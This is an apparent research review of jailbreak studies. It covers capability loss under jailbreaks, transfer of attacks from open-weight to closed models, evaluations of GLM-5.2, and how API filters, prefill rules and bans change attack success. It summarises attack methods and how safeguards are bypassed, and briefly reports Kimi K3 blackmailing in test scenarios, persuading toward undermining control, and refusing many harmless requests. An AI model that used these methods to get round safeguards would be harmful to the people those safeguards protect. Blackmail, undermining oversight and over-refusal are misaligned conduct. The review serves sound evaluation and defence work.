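Souly and colleagues suspected that so many non-refusals were useless because jailbreaks make models less capable. To test this, they applied their 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open-weight model whose developer had already removed its refusals. Since Dolphin answered without a jailbreak, any change in its scores had to come from a change in ability. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless multiple-choice questions.

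Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and measured it on questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, for example by fine-tuning them, then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. If B is the share of questions the original model gets right, and J is the share of correct answers among those the jailbroken model gives, then

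jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

The open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of a set of primary-school word problems. Under one attack, which uses a second model to rephrase the request, only about 8% of its answers were correct. The tax, meaning the share of normal accuracy lost, was therefore 91%. The largest tax across all the experiments was 92%.

Other attacks, including fine-tuning the model to undo its refusals, reduce its accuracy little or not at all. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and this loss of accuracy, which they call the jailbreak tax, so we can't judge the quality of the answers from the success rate. They also found that, for most attacks, the tax was about as high on a model with 405 billion weights as on one with 8 billion.

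### Do newer models still lose ability?

More recent evidence points the other way on that last question. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6, set to reason at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than the mid-range Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

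The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in some kind of code, which the weaker models often failed to decode. A model that can't decode the question will get it wrong however much biology it knows, so stronger models have an advantage on these attacks. The attacks with the highest tax in the earlier study reword the question instead, which may lose information that no model can recover.

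Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder tasks. The average loss across the Claude models was 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall and 21.8% on the one that requires the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by about 40%. A strong model will therefore answer a factual question almost as well when jailbroken, but it may be much worse at carrying out a long task.

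This is an average across jailbreaks, but an attacker can choose the most effective one. In this set, that jailbreak comes from an automated search that needs only query access, and it reduced Opus 4.6's performance at maximum effort by just 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe should not count on jailbreaks making it less capable. However, they helped the attacker somewhat by reporting the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and test. They also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than writing a usable protocol.

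### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measures refusal, detail and performance on long tasks separately. The results differ so much that no single success rate could summarise them.

For the first test, CAISI wrote 30 malicious cyber requests, each to be answered in a single reply. They included developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and evading common defences. Much security work has both good and bad uses, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It put the requests to the model directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Automatic graders decided whether each answer complied fully.

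GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without the jailbreak. CAISI also measured how detailed each answer was by counting the keywords it contained from a question-specific list. The best jailbreak tended to lower this count, so an attacker using it would often have gotten less detail than by asking directly.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models. It complied much more often than the American models and gave more detailed answers. Here, too, jailbreaks often reduced the detail. CAISI notes that this test measured compliance and detail, but not whether the answers were right.

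The third test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which an agent receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI recorded how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

The model earned about 21% of the available marks on the full benchmark of 41 flaws, where an automatic check establishes what each exploit can do. But refusal training did nothing to hold it back, so a jailbreak would have had no refusals to overcome. An ordinary jailbreak test can miss this kind of risk entirely, because it starts with requests that models refuse.

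CAISI tested the American models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched on, and GLM-5.2 with none. This matches what a member of the public would face in each case, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better refusal training.

### Why CAISI calls its results a lower bound

CAISI tested only prompting and did not try abliterated copies. Someone with the weights could use either, so the results are a lower bound on how easily they could misuse the model. The results may also understate what prompting can do, since a determined attacker might find a better jailbreak than the thirty public ones CAISI used.

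The bound does not apply to customers of Z.ai's own service. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding filters, to match what a self-hoster would have. It warns that tests through an API from Z.ai or another company, which would also measure any filters the provider runs, might give different results, especially for safeguards.

Self-hosting can introduce errors, because a badly configured model can behave differently. CAISI used the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to its users, and checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

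### Why another evaluator found no refusals

The non-profit SaferAI gave the same model offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The results probably differ because the two organisations asked for different things. CAISI's 30 requests included an explicit harmful purpose. Its exploit tasks gave the model a technical problem with no such purpose stated, and CAISI found no refusals on those either. If SaferAI's cyber tasks were more like the exploit tasks, the two organisations' results agree. A similar difference may explain the biology results, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2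 refused some sensitive questions and SaferAI found no refusals on tasks that also have legitimate uses.

On this reading, GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on the user's stated intention than on what its answer would make possible. It would refuse a person who announces a plan to break into a hospital's network, but not someone who asks for the same technical work without giving a reason. Other open-weight models may be similar. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that safeguards barely interfered with its evaluations of recent ones.

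Z.ai has since released a successor, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their figures look much worse than CAISI's for GLM-5.2, but showing that the newer model refuses less would require testing both models with the same requests, number of tries and judge.

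## When does an attack built on an open model work on a closed one?

If a prompt prepared on an open-weight model (the surrogate) also works on a closed one, the closed model's provider sees only the finished prompt, not the failed attempts that led to it. Papers on open-weight jailbreaks often give this as a reason their results matter for closed models too. Published success rates for such attacks on closed models range from zero to 100%.

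### What counts as transfer?

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, give a simple definition. A prompt p transfers from an original model to a new one if a judge c accepts both answers:

transfer(p) ⇔ c(original(p)) and c(new(p))

The transfer rate depends on what researchers divide by. Suppose an attacker prepares one prompt for each of 100 requests, 50 of the prompts work on the open model, and 20 of those also work on the closed model. The transfer rate is 40% if researchers divide by the prompts that worked on the open model, and 20% if they divide by all the requests. If the closed model would have answered 15 of the 100 requests without the attack, the attack may have gained the attacker as few as five answers.

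A prompt fitted to one model might work on another for several reasons. One possible reason is shared data, since some open models were trained on a closed model's answers. Another is that models trained on similar text may represent it in similar ways internally, so an input that causes an error in one also causes an error in the other. Developers also use similar safety training, which may leave similar gaps. These explanations lead to different predictions. If shared data is the main reason, for example, an attack should transfer best to the closed model whose answers the open model was trained on.

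### The first transferable suffixes

The idea that jailbreaks transfer widely comes largely from Zou, Wang and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used gradients to search for a suffix, a string of tokens that a user adds to the end of a harmful request. They wanted one suffix to work on many requests and several models, so they fitted it to 25 requests on small open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families. They then tested it on closed models with 388 requests.

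| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With one suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| With any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The attack clearly had an effect, because without it the models refused nearly all the requests. But it hardly worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since it doesn't account for the results on Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

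They also found that a suffix can fit the surrogate too well. Transfer to closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the suffix kept improving on the surrogates. *JailBound* (2026) reports a similar result for a different method. Prompts from its most aggressive search on the surrogate transferred less well than others. So the attack with the highest success rate on an open model may not be the one that works best on a closed model.

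### Failures to find broad transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, rebuilt the suffixes on the same groups of surrogates and tested them on 13 open models. They measured success more strictly than in the original study. They used a classifier to judge the answers instead of searching for refusal phrases, and they reported only the increase over the success rate of the request without a suffix.

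The average increase in attack success was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating sample answers were much easier to attack. Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B did not reliably work on Llama 2 13B, or the other way round. Even suffixes built on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average.

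This suggests that transfer depends heavily on how robust the target is, however closely related the surrogate is. But preference optimisation doesn't always prevent transfer. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which also had preference training, but found little transfer to GPT-4. Shared data would explain the GPT-3.5 result, though Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from closed models. The providers might have patched these models against the suffixes, since Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publishing, and nobody outside knew what filters the providers ran.

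Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied models that accept images as well as text. They used gradients to adjust an image until a model shown it would comply with many different harmful requests. Across more than 40 open models, an image always worked on the model they had fitted it to and almost never on any other. An image fitted to eight models at once worked on all eight, but still failed on models outside the group.

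The researchers then tested when an image built to attack one model would also work on others. A language model scored answers for being both harmful and helpful, and the attacked model scored about 87.5%. On three closely related models, which started from the same weights and had overlapping training data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training weakened the effect. When the attacked model had gone through its training data three times instead of once, it scored about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored with no attack.

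Optimizing the image on eight models nearly identical to the target brought the score close to its maximum, except when the target's training had an extra stage. An attacker will rarely have eight models that similar to a closed one, but might have at least one if a company has lightly fine-tuned an open-weight model and sells access to the result.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out transferable image attacks, and they contrast their results with the greater success of text attacks. Meade and colleagues likewise say that transferable suffixes may exist, but that this search doesn't find them reliably.

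### One method on six targets

The suffix method's results vary widely between targets. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built suffixes on Llama 2 7B and tested them on six other models, using two sets of harmful requests.

| Target | AdvBench (520 requests) | MaliciousInstruct (100 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 3.0% |
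| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 27.2% | 87.0% |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 95.0% |

The suffixes almost never worked on the larger model in the surrogate's family, but nearly always worked on Mistral 7B, which comes from another developer. On GPT-4, changing the test set more than tripled the success rate. Newer models have superseded both closed targets, so the table is more useful for showing how much the rates vary than for judging any current service. The table also doesn't show how often each model complied without a suffix, and some of the success on Vicuna and Mistral may reflect weak refusals.

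Lin and colleagues explain the failures by looking at which words most affect a model's reading of the request. In one example, a suffix accounted for 63% of the total influence on the surrogate, leaving little for the words that revealed the harmful purpose. On the larger Llama 2, the suffix's share fell to 35%. They argue that the search exploits details of the surrogate's weights, which another model doesn't share.

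One proposed method rewords the request instead of adding a suffix. When any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, the method succeeded on every MaliciousInstruct request to GPT-4 and on 97.7% of the AdvBench requests. The AdvBench figure fell to 63.6% when a language model also had to judge the answer harmful. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method passed the phrase check 79% of the time, but the answers averaged 1.74 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

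These results, too, reflect more than transfer, because the method can try several versions of an attack on the target model. When the researchers limited the method to one query per request on Llama 2 13B, its success rate fell from 100% to 73%.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

An attack can fail on a model from the same family and work on one from a different family, so family is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer. Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity inside the models is a better guide. They took 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights, giving 380 ordered pairs of source and target. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts, about two million answers in all.

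To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal representation of each one, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others whose representations were closest. If G_A is the set of all these instruction–neighbour links in model A, and G_B is the same for model B, then

similarity(A, B) = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|.

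The similarity is the number of links that both models have divided by the number that at least one has. If 50 of the 100 neighbours match for every instruction, the two lists together contain 150 different neighbours, so the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare. Using harmless instructions keeps refusals from affecting the measure.

For each pair, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on the source (the average score of its ten answers) predicted success on the target (a best score of at least 0.5). They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

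No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. AUROC varied among less similar pairs and was high for some. Among models with at least 14 billion weights, it rose fairly steadily with similarity.

However, a high AUROC does not mean that many attacks transfer. If only 10 of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, and those were the 10 strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. The attacker would know which prompts to try first, but the other 10,319 would fail. An outsider also can't calculate the similarity for a closed model, because that requires internal representations from both models.

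Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, which hides any difference between them. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but the largest open model in the test was much less vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. An attacker who uses a small open model to develop attacks on a large closed one is therefore working in the harder direction.

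Defenders can use small open models to help detect jailbreaks aimed at a larger model. Cai and colleagues run each incoming prompt through very small open models, then have a safety classifier check those models' draft answers before the large model sees the prompt. On average, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% compared with a classifier that read only the prompt, though the benefit varied widely.

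### Making the surrogate more like the target

An attacker can train a surrogate to be more like the target. Angell and colleagues trained three open surrogates on the answers that three other open models, the targets, gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included the surrogates' own refusals of harmful requests in the training data, so that there would still be refusals for an attack to overcome. In the pair that changed most, similarity between surrogate and target rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

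After researchers retrained the surrogates on another model's answers, attacks that were strong on the surrogates worked better on the target, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new suffixes built on the retrained surrogates. This is better evidence than the correlation across model pairs, because the researchers changed only the surrogate. But the retraining changes more than the measured similarity, and transfer didn't rise in step with that similarity, so other changes may have contributed.

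The experiment deliberately reproduces what may have happened by accident with Vicuna and ChatGPT. It also suggests that an attacker could prepare an attack on a closed model by sending its API only harmless questions. A provider might notice the volume of requests, but no single request would look like misuse. But all the targets in the main analysis were open models, so the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker would gain against a closed one.

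### When the open model writes the attacks

An open model can also act as the attacker instead of a surrogate. It writes a prompt, reads the closed model's reply and tries again. This doesn't require the two models to share a weakness, but the closed model's provider sees every attempt.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested how much the attacker's ability matters in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing requests, since a model with its safety training intact will often refuse to write attacks. They then used these models to run four published attack methods against 29 targets, for a total of more than 600 attacker–target pairs. Over 150 of those pairs had closed reasoning models as targets. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

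They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. If the attacker answers a share a of the questions correctly and the target a share t, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. For each target, they fitted a straight line to the attack success rate (ASR) on the same logit scale:

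logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

The success rate, expressed as a percentage, follows an S-shaped curve. Across most of the targets, the median k was 1.73 and the median b was −0.79. The table uses these medians for a hypothetical closed model that scores 85%.

| Attacker's score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (about the strongest attacker in the study) | −1.25 | 5% |
| 80% | −0.35 | 20% |
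| 85% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.46 | 50% |

On this curve, an open model that catches up with a fixed closed model becomes about six times as successful at attacking it. If the closed model also improves and the gap stays the same, the success rate doesn't change. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. They also expect human attackers to become less effective, because human ability stays roughly fixed while the targets improve.

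The evidence is weakest for the case that matters most here, where an open model is as capable as the closed model it attacks. Every closed reasoning model tested was more capable than every attacker. The prediction for equally capable models is based only on attacks against other open models.

Safety training can also move a model off the curve. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted. MMLU-Pro is also only a rough measure of skill at attacking. The attackers' success tracked their scores on the social-science questions more closely than their scores on science and engineering, perhaps because attacking involves persuasion. A weak model trained to write jailbreaks could do better than its general ability suggests.

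### Attacking many models at once

Someone who wants a harmful answer may not care which model provides it. Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, counted a request as successful if at least one model in a group gave a harmful answer. They first ran the suffix attack separately on four open models from different families. It succeeded on 24.0%, 36.5%, 28.8% and 46.2% of requests for the individual models, but at least one of the four answered harmfully on 75.0%.

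We can compare this with what would happen if the four results were independent:

1 − (0.760 × 0.635 × 0.712 × 0.538) ≈ 82%.

The actual figure is only slightly lower than independent failures would give, so the models mostly failed on different requests. For four Llama models, independent failures would give about 57%, but the actual figure was 39.3%. Their failures overlapped much more, which fits the idea that related models share weaknesses. Some of the overlap could also come from requests that are easier or harder for every model to refuse.

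That experiment did not test transfer, because the researchers fitted a separate attack to each model. In another experiment, Xiang and colleagues prepared image attacks on four open models and used them on four closed ones. They chose open models that seemed related to the targets, such as an open Qwen model for the closed Qwen-VL-Max and Google's open Gemma 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attacks succeeded on 46% to 61% of requests, depending on the target, and on 86.8% of requests they succeeded against at least one target. Success rates were lower when open models and targets were paired at random.

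These rates are much higher than Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest. One likely reason is that Xiang and colleagues generated a new image for each request, whereas in the earlier study a single image had to work for every request. Xiang and colleagues also don't report success rates for the closed models without an attack, so we can't tell how much the images added. The closed models they tested, which also included GPT-4o, are no longer current.

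The group result means that a fairly low attack success rate on one provider's model may not protect the public much if people can use other models. The models available to an attacker could include an open model whose refusals someone has already removed, in which case the closed models are worth attacking only if they give better answers.

### Tests on newer closed models

The original suffix method works poorly on newer closed models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several attacks prepared on the open model Qwen3-8B. The 2023 suffix method succeeded on 2.0% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack in which a language model writes readable prompts succeeded on 18.7% and 27.3%, and the paper's own method on 64.0% and 71.3%. The test of the paper's method used prompts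 that had already worked on Qwen3-8B, so an attacker starting with a fresh list of requests could do worse.

Improved suffixes still transfer to few closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a suffix built on Vicuna 7B, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. Much as in 2023, Vicuna works best as a surrogate for the ChatGPT model of its own period.

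A test on newer models shows why the rate without an attack matters. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) built an image attack on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tried it on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Target | No attack | With the image attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The middle column shows that the image made almost no difference to GPT-5 and that Claude complied less often with it than without it, so the success rates of 26% and 20% are not evidence of partial transfer. The paper attributes this to the surrogate's size, which it estimates at less than a tenth of the targets', and says a larger one would have cost too much to use. That is plausible, but better safety training or the providers' own defences could have had the same effect.

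*JailBound*, published in November 2026, also found large differences between developers' models. Prompts prepared on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded between 24% and 50% of the time on four Llama models. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest transfer rates in the study, and Gemini models fell between those and the Llama models.

When an attack fails on a public service, we can't tell from the result alone whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. The comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude models by Fasano and colleagues has the same limitation, because both the models and the safeguards differed. The combined result of model and filters is what matters to a customer of the service, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work if the provider changed its filters.

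### Where should we expect transfer?

An attack built on an open model is most likely to work on a closed service when that service runs an open-weight model or a close relative of one. For other targets, success depends a lot on the attack.

| Situation | Expectation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Service runs an unmodified open-weight model | Likely to work on the model itself | The weights are identical |
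| Service runs a lightly fine-tuned open-weight model | Fairly likely, less so after more training | Image attacks on near-twins |
| Surrogate has learned from the target's answers | Better than with an ordinary surrogate | Three pairs of open models; possibly Vicuna and GPT-3.5 |
| Readable prompt from a recent open model, used on a smaller closed model | Possible, with very different rates by method | Tests on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
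| Suffix or universal image from a small, unrelated model, used on a leading closed model | Doubtful | Failed replications; tests on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Open model writes attacks on a closed model no more capable than itself | Untested in the scaling study | Extrapolation from open targets |

Better tests would not be hard to design. Researchers could send a closed model both the plain requests and the prepared prompts, with the same number of tries for each, and have the same judge score the answers. They could repeat this with surrogates of several sizes to see whether size explains the failures on leading models. Only the provider could fully separate the model's refusals from blocking by its filters, by running the same prompts with the filters off.

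## What changes when the model is served through an API?

When a company serves a model, customers send text and get text back, and the company controls everything in between. The table shows how each kind of control affects attacks that work on a downloaded model.

| What the server controls | Attacks it removes | Attacks it makes costlier | Attacks it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Abliteration, embedding noise, and fine-tuning unless the provider offers it | None | Finished prompts, including ones built on a downloaded copy |
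| Chat template | Faked role markers, if the server treats them as ordinary text | None | Prompts that use the roles normally |
| Prefill | Prefill, if the server rejects it | None | Attacks that don't need it |
| Input and output filters | None for certain | Those with a recognisable request or answer | Harmful work that looks ordinary |
| Monitoring and bans | None | Those that need many tries | A prompt that works the first time |
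| Identity checks | None | Coming back after a ban | Misuse by verified customers |
| Patches | The attack they target, if they work | Close variants of it | New attacks, and any attack on a copy someone has already downloaded |

Providers don't have to use all of these controls, and some use very few.

### The template and prefill

On a typical API, customers label each message with a role and the server adds the markers that separate the roles. This stops customers from breaking the format, but they can often still decide what goes into it. According to DeepSeek's current documentation, *Chat Completions API*, customers write the system message and can supply the model's earlier replies, so they can present the model with a conversation that never took place.

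Anthropic slightly restricts how customers can edit a conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2, the server returns an error if a customer edits an earlier part of the conversation and then sends back the reasoning that Claude produced after that point, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Customers can still edit the conversation if they leave that reasoning out.

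Some providers allow prefill and others block it. Claude Fable 5.2's API returns an error when a customer tries it. DeepSeek offers prefill as a beta feature and also lets callers write the start of the model's reasoning. Moonshot AI documents prefill for Kimi K3 in *Partial Mode*. Huawei Cloud offers it for DeepSeek-V3.2, and Alibaba Cloud offers it for a Qwen coding model. So if prefill attacks often succeed on a downloaded DeepSeek or Kimi model, they may well often succeed through the official API too, unless a filter catches the request or the answer.

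Some API settings matter less when the model is open-weight. DeepSeek's API can return the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely next tokens. Wang and colleagues used this kind of information to search for jailbreak prompts against closed models. Hiding these probabilities would not protect DeepSeek-V4-Pro much, because an attacker can compute them on a downloaded copy.

### Filters on requests and answers

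A provider can run a classifier, usually a smaller model, on the request, the answer or both. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers for areas such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology, which can stop a request before Claude starts to answer or partway through. A customer can have another Claude model take over when this happens, and for some subjects Anthropic recommends a less capable one.

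Filtering the model's answers helps against prompts optimised on an open copy. An input filter may miss such a prompt because it looks like nonsense, but the attacker wants a readable answer, which an output filter can check for harmful content. Filters are less effective when neither the request nor the answer looks harmful by itself, as in the exploit tasks that CAISI gave GLM-5.2.

Who can turn the filter on also matters. DeepSeek runs some checks by default, and callers can switch on a stronger review of inputs and outputs. The stronger review helps a business stop its own users from misusing a chatbot, but a misuser with their own DeepSeek account can leave it off.

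### Monitoring, bans and identity checks

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it keeps sending them, it loses access, usually after seven days. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs more checks. Businesses can choose to give OpenAI an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole business.

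A ban mainly hurts attackers who need many tries. The search by Wang and colleagues uses hundreds of queries per request, so a provider has many chances to notice it. An attacker who has already found a working prompt on an open-weight copy might need only one query.

Bans can also come too late. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one example. On August 6, 2026, the audit sent multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to OpenAI's API, and on August 8 it sent more biology material. Later that day, OpenAI revoked the auditor's key for prohibited biological use. Agarwal searched the logs and found no request that OpenAI had refused or cut short for that reason. An attacker in the same position would have kept two days of answers. The ban was also a false alarm, because the auditor was testing models for safety.

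Anthropic charges for some refused requests, including those its biology classifier stops before any answer, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a thousand refused requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $8. That won't deter anyone serious, but refused requests also count towards the customer's rate limit. Anthropic also requires customers of this model to let it keep their data for 30 days, which gives it time to investigate misuse.

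Many people reach a model through another company's product, which makes it harder to ban the right person. Since October 2026, platforms and resellers have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic can then ban only that customer.

A banned person can come back with a new account unless the provider checks who they are. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, but anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2 through the API without approval. A provider may know little about its ordinary customers. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality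 in real time.

### Two filters and a ban

An invented example shows how much these layers could do together. Suppose a prompt gets past a model's refusals 99% of the time. A provider serves the model with a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and the attack slips past each of them 10% of the time. If the three layers fail independently, the chance that one try succeeds is

0.99 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0099, or about 1%.

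The provider also bans an account after 20 tries. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0099)^20 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

Someone who hosts the model themselves would almost always succeed on the first try, but a customer of this service would usually fail, even after using up a whole account.

In practice, layers do not fail independently. Both filters may be small models trained on similar examples of misuse, so a prompt that fools one is more likely than an average prompt to fool the other. Twenty tries may also be twenty versions of the same idea, which tend to succeed or fail together. The table holds each layer's failure rate constant and changes only how the failures overlap.

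| How failures overlap | Success on one try | At least one success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and tries are all independent | 1% | 18% |
| Both filters miss exactly the same prompts, and tries are independent | 10% | 88% |
| Filters are independent, but all 20 tries succeed or fail together | 1% | 1% |

So each filter's failure rate is not enough to work out how well the filters together protect the service. The provider has to test the whole system, preferably against people who adapt to it. In the last row, a single attacker will probably fail, but the rare one who finds a method that works can reuse it and share it with others.

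Overlap can also help the defender. An odd string of tokens that reliably gets past the model's refusals may be easier for an input filter to spot than a normal question. If so, the filter is best at catching the prompts that defeat the refusals, and the real success rate could be below 1%.

How well the ban works depends on the checks on new accounts. An attacker who can open five accounts gets 100 tries, which raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to about 63% if the tries are independent.

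### DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its own API

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the official DeepSeek API (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism when asked directly. FAR.AI then tried three attacks, none of which needed much machine-learning expertise.

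| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the customer must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for an older model | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message |
| Prefill | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the answer |

Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across subjects. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

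The attack that needed the least access was also the quickest and the most successful. If DeepSeek had rejected prefill, it would have stopped only the slowest of the three attacks. Anyone with access to the API could have used the public jailbreak.

Someone had written that jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared it on social media, and it worked on the new model without changes. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to address it. Nobody can patch the copies that people have downloaded, but this test ran on DeepSeek's servers, where the company could have added a filter for a prompt that was already public.

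The results show that serving a model through an API doesn't protect it unless the provider adds safeguards that work. Whatever checks DeepSeek ran by default in May made almost no difference to these attacks. We can't judge from these results how well DeepSeek's optional stronger review works, and it may not have existed at the time.

A test without a good jailbreak could have missed the problem. In Agarwal's audit, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.032 out of 1 on StrongREJECT's fixed set of requests. That score is consistent with FAR.AI's finding, because the model also refused every request FAR.AI made directly.

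### Kimi K3 served in two ways

Because anyone can host an open-weight model, customers can often choose between services with different safeguards. Agarwal tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two such services. Moonshot's own service ran a filter, and the model reasoned before it answered. The hosting company Together ran the official weights without such a filter, and Agarwal turned reasoning off for that test.

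| Measure | Moonshot: filter and reasoning on | Together: filter and reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the judge |
| Attempts to persuade people on topics about undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusals of unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the filter, because reasoning changed at the same time. The blackmail rate might have fallen because the filter blocked the model's answer, or because its reasoning led it not to blackmail. The model often identified the scenarios as tests, which makes the second explanation plausible. Agarwal also treats the results as the combined effect of both settings.

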